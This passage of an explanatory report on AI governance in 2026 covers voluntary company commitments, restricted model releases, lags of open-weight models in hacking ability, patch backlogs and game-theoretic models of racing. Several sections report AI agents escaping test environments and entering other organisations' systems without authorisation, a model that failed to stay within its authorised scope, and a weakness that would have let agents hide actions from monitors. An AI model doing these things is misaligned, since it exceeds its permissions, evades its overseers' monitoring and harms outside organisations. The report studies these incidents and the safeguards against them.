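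The commitments were worded too generally to score directly, so Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, one commitment on research into social risks became four indicators, covering trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

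Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their colleagues. They would have agreed roughly half the time if they had given out about as many points at random, so the promises were often hard to judge even after being translated into indicators.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the first group's two-month head start probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7%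 for the other ten companies.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. The highest average was 92.2%, for marking AI-generated images and sound, but companies that made no models for generating them got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%. The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws averaged 34.4%, and half the companies scored nothing on it.

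Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven of the 16 scoring zero and none earning all three points. The paper reports the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but 22.9% is impossible because the other five companies earned at most two points each, which caps the average at 21%. Failing to protect the weights could undo several other safeguards at once, since a thief who copies them gets the model without the developer's monitoring or account checks.

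These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as compliance. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish how they met their commitments, and a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Some secrecy is sensible, because security details can help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for protecting weights, which suggests that other companies could disclose more.

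The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. The study also does not estimate what companies would have done without the promises. For instance, every company publicly described its models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. The average of 53.3% means that the public could confirm about half of what the companies had promised, but the companies did not necessarily break the other half.

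Some of the lowest-scoring indicators matter most for adaptation. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, which gives officials early notice so they can prepare. No company earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand what AI can do and how it may affect them.

### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

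Companies can rewrite their promises, which a compliance score doesn't measure. Anthropic, which ranked second in the study, had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026 when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Anthropic justified the change by citing what could happen if one developer paused to add safeguards and others did not.

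Anthropic changed the policy openly and can still pause when it thinks pausing would help. But the old pledge was valuable because it applied when Anthropic would have the most to lose by pausing. A government that had relied on the pledge in its planning lost that assurance, even though Anthropic broke no rule.

Anthropic also broke no rule when it reportedly decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute. The decision is not evidence that the model was unsafe, and Anthropic could have tested it thoroughly in other ways. But the British government lost a chance to learn about the model's capabilities before the public could use them.

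### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 several companies found that their AI agents had done things nobody had authorised. Besides OpenAI's break-ins in July, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta disclosed that a model had gone beyond its test environment. In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

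An agent's escape does not prove that its developer broke a promise. A company could keep the 2023 commitments, which covered matters such as testing and security, and still overlook a flaw in a test environment. Some of the incidents happened because companies were testing for dangerous abilities, as they had said they would.

The incidents show where the guardrails had gaps. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. It did not monitor all training runs or all other uses of models with tools. After retrospective tests, the company concluded that the safeguards it already applied to its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it had not applied them where the agents were running.

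OpenAI could correct this without waiting for a new law. It now requires monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) and all evaluations that use tools. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

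OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A company willing to bear that cost is probably taking the problem seriously. But it could reduce the monitoring later if the cost became too high, and outsiders might not find out.

### How much did the companies slow down?

The companies' own pauses are the strongest evidence that voluntary restraint can affect AI development and not just paperwork. After the July break-ins, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI said the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

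Anthropic claimed in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days after that report, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its earlier confidence is a reason to be cautious about any company's judgment of its own safeguards.

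OpenAI paused again after the September incident, this time stopping the training of its most capable models. Around the same time, according to a Wall Street Journal report, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This may be the clearest recorded case of restraint, since no regulator had ordered OpenAI to give up the launch. It also shows how little can be inferred from one model about the next, since the original Astra had never gone after a forbidden target in OpenAI's honeypot tests.

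The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending its September pause after 11 days. During the pause, the company cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some escaped through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. The company found no easy route to the internet that an agent could have used without its monitors detecting it.

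The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. It revealed that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, to run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. After OpenAI reported the flaw, they released one that users could install to protect themselves.

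However, the pauses were short. OpenAI's lasted two weeks and 11 days, or 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress at the company, which they did not, the delay would be less than a fifth of the 131 days that METR's time horizon has taken to double since 2023. Twenty-five days is enough time for engineers to fix a test environment, but not for hospitals to replace their old software. OpenAI also based its conditions for restarting on the security of its own systems, not on whether the rest of society was any readier.

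Outsiders also had to take the company's word for when the pause ended. OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A rival deciding whether to pause too, or an official deciding how urgently to act, would have wanted to know sooner.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

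Each company agreed to establish four layers of control, which Free Press Journal quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
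3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in some ways. It applies during training, when many of the 2026 incidents happened, so an agent that breaks into another company's systems would now be evidence that the first layer had failed. It also calls for outside assessment of the safeguards, which OpenAI's framework made optional.

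The accord leaves nearly all the details to the companies. Its four layers include no capability threshold, no test that a model must pass and no conditions under which a company must delay a release. A company can choose its own auditor and decide how much the auditor sees. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that deceives the public about keeping its promises.

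Wang and colleagues had recommended a year earlier that such commitments be precise, suit the kind of company making them, and let the public verify the results. The accord does little of this. It calls for "robust" controls without defining them, and applies the same four layers to OpenAI and to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. The external auditor could provide some verification, but the four layers do not require anyone to publish the audit.

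Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts the accord with an order Trump issued in June. That order set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, whereas in September he endorsed what he called "self-policing". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, to coordinate federal policy. A report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of the announcement.

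A pilot at OpenAI earlier in 2026 gives some idea of what the third layer could achieve. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed the company's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October. Outside evaluators can evidently find faults that a company has missed, but they need continued access to check whether it has fixed them.

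The signatories' main joint step since September has been to set deadlines. On 3 December their representatives met administration officials and agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need to develop auditing standards.

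None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it is too soon to tell whether the companies will meet them. Their order is awkward because an auditor hired in December may start work a month before a company has to settle the minimum standards for the controls under audit. Until the industry agrees on how to audit such controls, favourable reports on two companies may not mean the same thing.

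## How much time does a gradual or restricted release buy?

A developer's most direct guardrail is choosing who may use a model. In a *restricted release*, it gives only selected users access to the model or its riskiest functions, either before a public release or instead of one. This gives everyone else time to prepare, but only until another developer offers the same ability without restrictions.

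### Why the time runs out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do, so they know what to prepare for.

Toner argues that restrictions can't extend the buffer indefinitely, because a dangerous ability gets cheaper to reproduce while remaining just as dangerous. If a model can help a novice attack a power grid today, a much cheaper model will be able to do the same in two years. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first guard a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains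 traces of uranium.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. The *access effect* lets developers with less money reach a given capability, and the *performance effect* gives every developer a better model for the same money. The biggest spender therefore reaches a capability first, and can train something better by the time others reach it.

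Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the delay. If the cost of training a model with some capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget can afford it after *T* years, where

T = log k / log r

Mosaic reports that the cost of matching GPT-3 fell tenfold in two years, which makes *r* about 3.2. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait two years to match the leader, and one with a hundredth would wait four.

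Attackers can get the capability much sooner, because they don't have to train a model themselves. Once any developer publishes an *open-weight* model with that capability, anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The buffer ends when the first developer willing to publish catches up, even if nobody else can afford to train such a model.

The leader's newer model can help defenders in the meantime, but Toner treats this as only one part of a defence. She would also train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery after large attacks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. In her view, developers can gain more time for this work by delaying wide availability, and researchers can do so by forecasting capabilities earlier. She limits the argument to misuse by people. A buffer offers little protection against AI agents that cause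 harm on their own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing a new open-weight model's release date with that of a closed model that performs about as well. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its general capabilities index.

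For hacking, the best-documented estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tests of skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

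The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on one that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they include no human defenders. The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

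Other estimates are similar. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in a study of models released up to February 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. All of these estimates could be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The estimates could also be too long, because testers often run open models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

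A lag measured this way shows how quickly past capabilities spread, but a sudden advance could take longer to copy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, was still significantly below the newest frontier models. If Epoch's October estimate counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model matched the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

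The lag also depends on the skill. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed them on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to delay publishing its weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first.

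### Who received Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

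Anthropic kept the model from the public and offered it to defenders through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In June, it added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare.

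The public had to wait nine weeks for a model of this class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Selected users got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had acknowledged that the company had not yet built strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. The safeguards may have been nearly ready by then, but the quick change makes it hard for outsiders to know what standard Anthropic applied.

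Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted organisations, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with different safeguards. In September, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, initially to a small group of testers. The blogger jyn writes that OpenAI's Daybreak programme, like Glasswing, works with outside organisations to fix flaws before open models catch up.

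Withholding only some functions lets the public use the rest of the model, but the time this buys depends on how well the safeguards work. In OpenAI's own test, Astra failed to refuse some forbidden hacking requests, which criminals couldn't make at all if they had no access to the model.

Neither kind of restriction stops a rival from training an equally capable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. Withholding a model may slow them slightly, because they can't train on its answers. But a restricted release mostly reserves the model for defenders during the lead that the developer already has.

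### Repairs are slower than discoveries

Defenders with their own staff used that lead well. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks, mostly in their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

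Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, is a harder case. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. An earlier version of the figures appears on the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
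| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws roughly tripled in 164 days, as maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. An intermediate count of 421 patches in late August suggests that the pace of repair hardly changed over the period.

The bottleneck is the human work of reviewing and patching flaws. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

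The totals warrant some caution. Many reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed duplicates in November, so comparisons with earlier totals are less exact. Anthropic also misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce.

Garrity (2026), working for the security company VulnCheck, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the August figures were inconsistent. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's ledger of individual findings showed 202. Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. The backlog is therefore probably less dangerous than Anthropic's early announcements implied. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing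 Update* that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims.

A patch protects people only once they install it. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. If the patch takes almost the full 90 days, researchers publish the flaw more than four months after finding it, which is about as long as the shortest estimates of the open-weight lag.

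Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. They have long been able to work backwards from a patch to an attack, but this used to take scarce expertise. Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of the 18 recent Firefox patches that Anthropic gave it. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had also built attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

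Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. That precaution is less useful if a cheap model can work out the flaw from the repaired code. For this kind of attack, the time bought by restricting Mythos Preview's release had run out by October, even though open models may still have been less capable overall.

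### How many flaws could defenders repair in time?

A simple model shows why a few extra months could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* months. After a buffer of *t* months, the share still open is

2^(−t/h)

If *h* is two months, a four-month buffer leaves 25% of the flaws open and a seven-month buffer leaves about 9%. Z.ai's two-week delay would remove about 15% of the flaws open when it began.

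The open-source figures suggest that two months is far too optimistic for volunteers. Even if all 629 patches by November were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 61% of those reports would still have been open. That implies that *h* is at least about seven and a half months, unless many of the reports were duplicates or mistakes.

| Assumption | Open after 4 months | Open after 7 months |
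|---|---|---|
| Defenders repair half of what remains every 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| The same, but a fifth of systems never get a patch | 40% | 27% |
| Defenders repair half of what remains every 7.5 months | 69% | 52% |

The second row accounts for abandoned devices and equipment that nobody can switch off to update. A longer buffer does not help with these unless the owner replaces or disconnects them.

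The model also leaves out newly found flaws. If defenders start with 1,000 flaws, repair half every two months, and people find another 100 every month, about 350 remain after seven months, rather than the 90 or so that would remain without new discoveries. The number then settles near 290. A particular network can also be unsafe even when only a small share of flaws remains open. If a network starts with ten flaws and each has a 9% chance of remaining open, independently of the others, there is about a 60% chance that an attacker can use at least one.

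Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is more hopeful about the long run, saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". This is plausible for Firefox, because Mozilla employs people to fix it and can send updates to its users, but less plausible for a small open-source project whose maintainer is already asking for fewer reports.

### The case for gradual public release

Some people think a developer should release improvements to everyone in small steps. OpenAI has long defended a version of this approach, which it calls iterative deployment. Supporters of the approach argue that people adapt only to what they can use. A hospital manager who has watched a model find a flaw in her own software has a better reason to pay for repairs than one who has only read that models can do this.

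Some of the repair figures support them. In the three weeks to 22 May, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws through a tool called Claude Security. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because the businesses were repairing their own code and didn't have to coordinate with volunteers. Still, many defenders with a weaker model can evidently fix a lot of flaws.

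Supporters also worry that withholding models makes each change more abrupt, but that depends on how a company withholds them. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, a developer that releases a model every three months adds 3.5 points each time. Delaying every release by four months would give the public the same small steps later, while skipping every second release would double the steps to 7 points. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was closer to a delay, and the model was already unusually far ahead of the trend before Anthropic decided who could have it.

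The main reply is that people can benefit from a model without using it. Someone who installs a Firefox update gets the repairs Mozilla made with the help of Mythos Preview. An early public release would have given attackers the same model before Mozilla had finished those repairs. The argument for public access is much stronger where adaptation depends on experience and misuse is less dangerous. A teacher can't easily redesign an exam around a model she has never tried. Anthropic and OpenAI now release models to the public but withhold their hacking functions, which serves both the teacher and the Firefox user as long as the safeguards work.

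Restricted access also leaves out many of the defenders it is supposed to help. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the June expansion. Even if the total needing access is just 200,000, that is about one in a thousand. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a press report that named 14 countries in the expansion, all friendly to the United States and none in Africa or Latin America.

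Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, so repairs to their software protect many people besides the partners. Those repairs do little for an organisation running old or custom-built software that no partner maintains.

Defenders can also lose access. After the June releases, the US government used export controls to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for defenders. When the government lifted the controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it had restored access for a set of American organisations. Defenders elsewhere therefore had reason to doubt that they could rely on the model.

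Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models. That opens the programme to many more defenders, but a small hospital may have no security team to apply. Such a hospital still depends on its suppliers to fix their software and on its own staff to install the updates.

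## Can rival companies and states agree to hold back?

Rivals would have to hold back together to give society more time than a restricted release can. Several heads of AI companies say they would welcome this, but each company has a reason to keep going if it doubts that the others will hold back. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when an agreement could hold.

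### Why a promise needs a penalty

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

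A promise to hold back does not change these numbers. Now suppose that outsiders detect a broken promise with probability *d*, and that the company then suffers a penalty *F*. If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 − *dF* on average by breaking it. The promise therefore holds only if

dF > 1

If outsiders detect half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2. If they detect one in ten, it has to exceed 10, which is more than twice what a company could get by winning the race. The penalty has to be larger still if inspectors also penalise an honest company with probability *f*. The condition is then (*d* − *f*)*F* > 1, where *d* is the probability of detecting a violation and *F* is the penalty. A vague rule that inspectors often misapply is therefore a weak deterrent even with large fines.

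Companies that compete for many years can sometimes punish each other for cheating without a regulator. Suppose each of two companies holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A company that cheats gets a payoff of 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It does better by holding back as long as it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But this threat fails if cheating stays secret, or if a company believes the next round could decide the whole race.

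### Why more rivals and more information can add to the danger

Real companies also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this choice for *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The smaller μ is, the more winning depends on taking risks rather than on capability.

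A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The teams' best choices depend on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e).
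- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team simply chooses full safety.

The last formula is the easiest to derive. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the second team has to cut its own to just below *s* − Δ. Its payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e* to stay ahead. If the two best teams are level, Δ is zero and the winner takes no precautions.

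Here is the chance of a disaster when *e* = 1 and μ = 4:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% |

Having more teams increases the danger here because the top two are likely to be closer together. Knowing where they stand also increases it, because a team that knows the race is close cuts its precautions. A team that doesn't know its position has less reason to do so, since it might already be far ahead and gain nothing from cutting them.

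Both effects depend on the model's parameter values. If enmity is low and teams know only their own capability, an extra team can reduce the danger, since the winner is more likely to be skilled enough to take precautions and still win. If skill hardly matters and enmity is below 1, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. The model assumes that there is a single winner, that each team chooses only once, and that teams cannot make a deal.

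The information in this model is about capabilities. In the two-company example, by contrast, knowing whether a rival has broken a promise makes the promise easier to keep. This is a reason to prefer inspectors who report violations but don't reveal how far ahead each company is.

### Voluntary pledges with sanctions

If promises need penalties, a government could simply punish every company that takes risks. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, argue that this can do more harm than good. In their model, two teams race through a series of development steps towards a large prize. A team that takes precautions pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. A team that skips them pays nothing and moves at speed *s*, which is greater than 1, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained. (Here *s*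 means speed, not safety.)

The outcome depends on the probability of disaster, *p*. If both teams are reckless, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. As a pair, they are better off reckless if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. For teams that double their speed by skipping precautions, this gives three zones:

- Below a 50% chance of disaster, recklessness is better for the pair, and teams choose it.
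- Between 50% and about 83%, the pair would be better off safe, but each team still tends towards recklessness.
- Above about 83%, teams choose safety without being told to.

Only the middle zone needs a regulator. Penalizing all risk-taking would help there but would also discourage useful risks in the first zone. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know both the danger and the speed advantage in advance, and it usually knows neither early in a technology's development.

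Han and colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to sign a pledge. A team that signs takes precautions if its rival signs too, and races if its rival refuses. If it signs and then cheats, it faces a sanction from the other team or from an outside institution such as the European Union. A team that openly refuses to sign faces no sanction, but refusing still has a downside because the team must compete against a rival that is also racing.

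In their simulations, this arrangement produced more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone, without suppressing risk-taking in the first zone. Voluntary pledges also worked only when someone enforced them. The White House accord includes no penalty, so it lacks the enforcement that pledges need in this model.

The warning about over-regulation is less convincing for frontier AI. In the model's equations, only the reckless team loses anything in a disaster, and it loses only its gains, which is why a 49% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly harm people outside the company. Once their losses are included, precautions become worthwhile at a much lower probability of disaster.

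### Amodei's three steps

The most detailed plan for rivals to slow down together comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He does not want to stop training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks that even a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the danger, provided that companies spent it on alignment. His plan has three steps:

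1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to that of an employee. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

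The first step raises the chance of detecting a broken promise. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. But evaluators have received less access than promised. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are holding back full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

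Evaluators may also hesitate to upset a company that pays them. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accountants who audit public companies have the same conflict of interest, and the law sets professional duties and penalties for them.

Detection is useful only if it leads to action, so Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), proposes principles for legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block training, internal use or release. Embedded evaluators would become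 compulsory.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on AI that helps to build its own successor. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one, but could use it for safety work immediately. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The company's older models could still help during the wait, so the rule would delay the company by less than the full waiting period.

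The fifth principle would stop companies from training or releasing models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he leaves an agency to set the thresholds.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit on its own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. The gap fits the two-company example, since a company that waits alone loses ground while its rivals carry on.

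Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares to the public. A false statement in such a filing can lead to penalties, so the delay is probably real. However, securities law does not punish a company for ending a pause early.

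### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Any agreement to stop at a certain capability needs a way to measure capability across companies. According to Reuters, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on 22 November 2026 and wants to use *perplexity* (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements for them.

A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are short words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*ᵢ. Then

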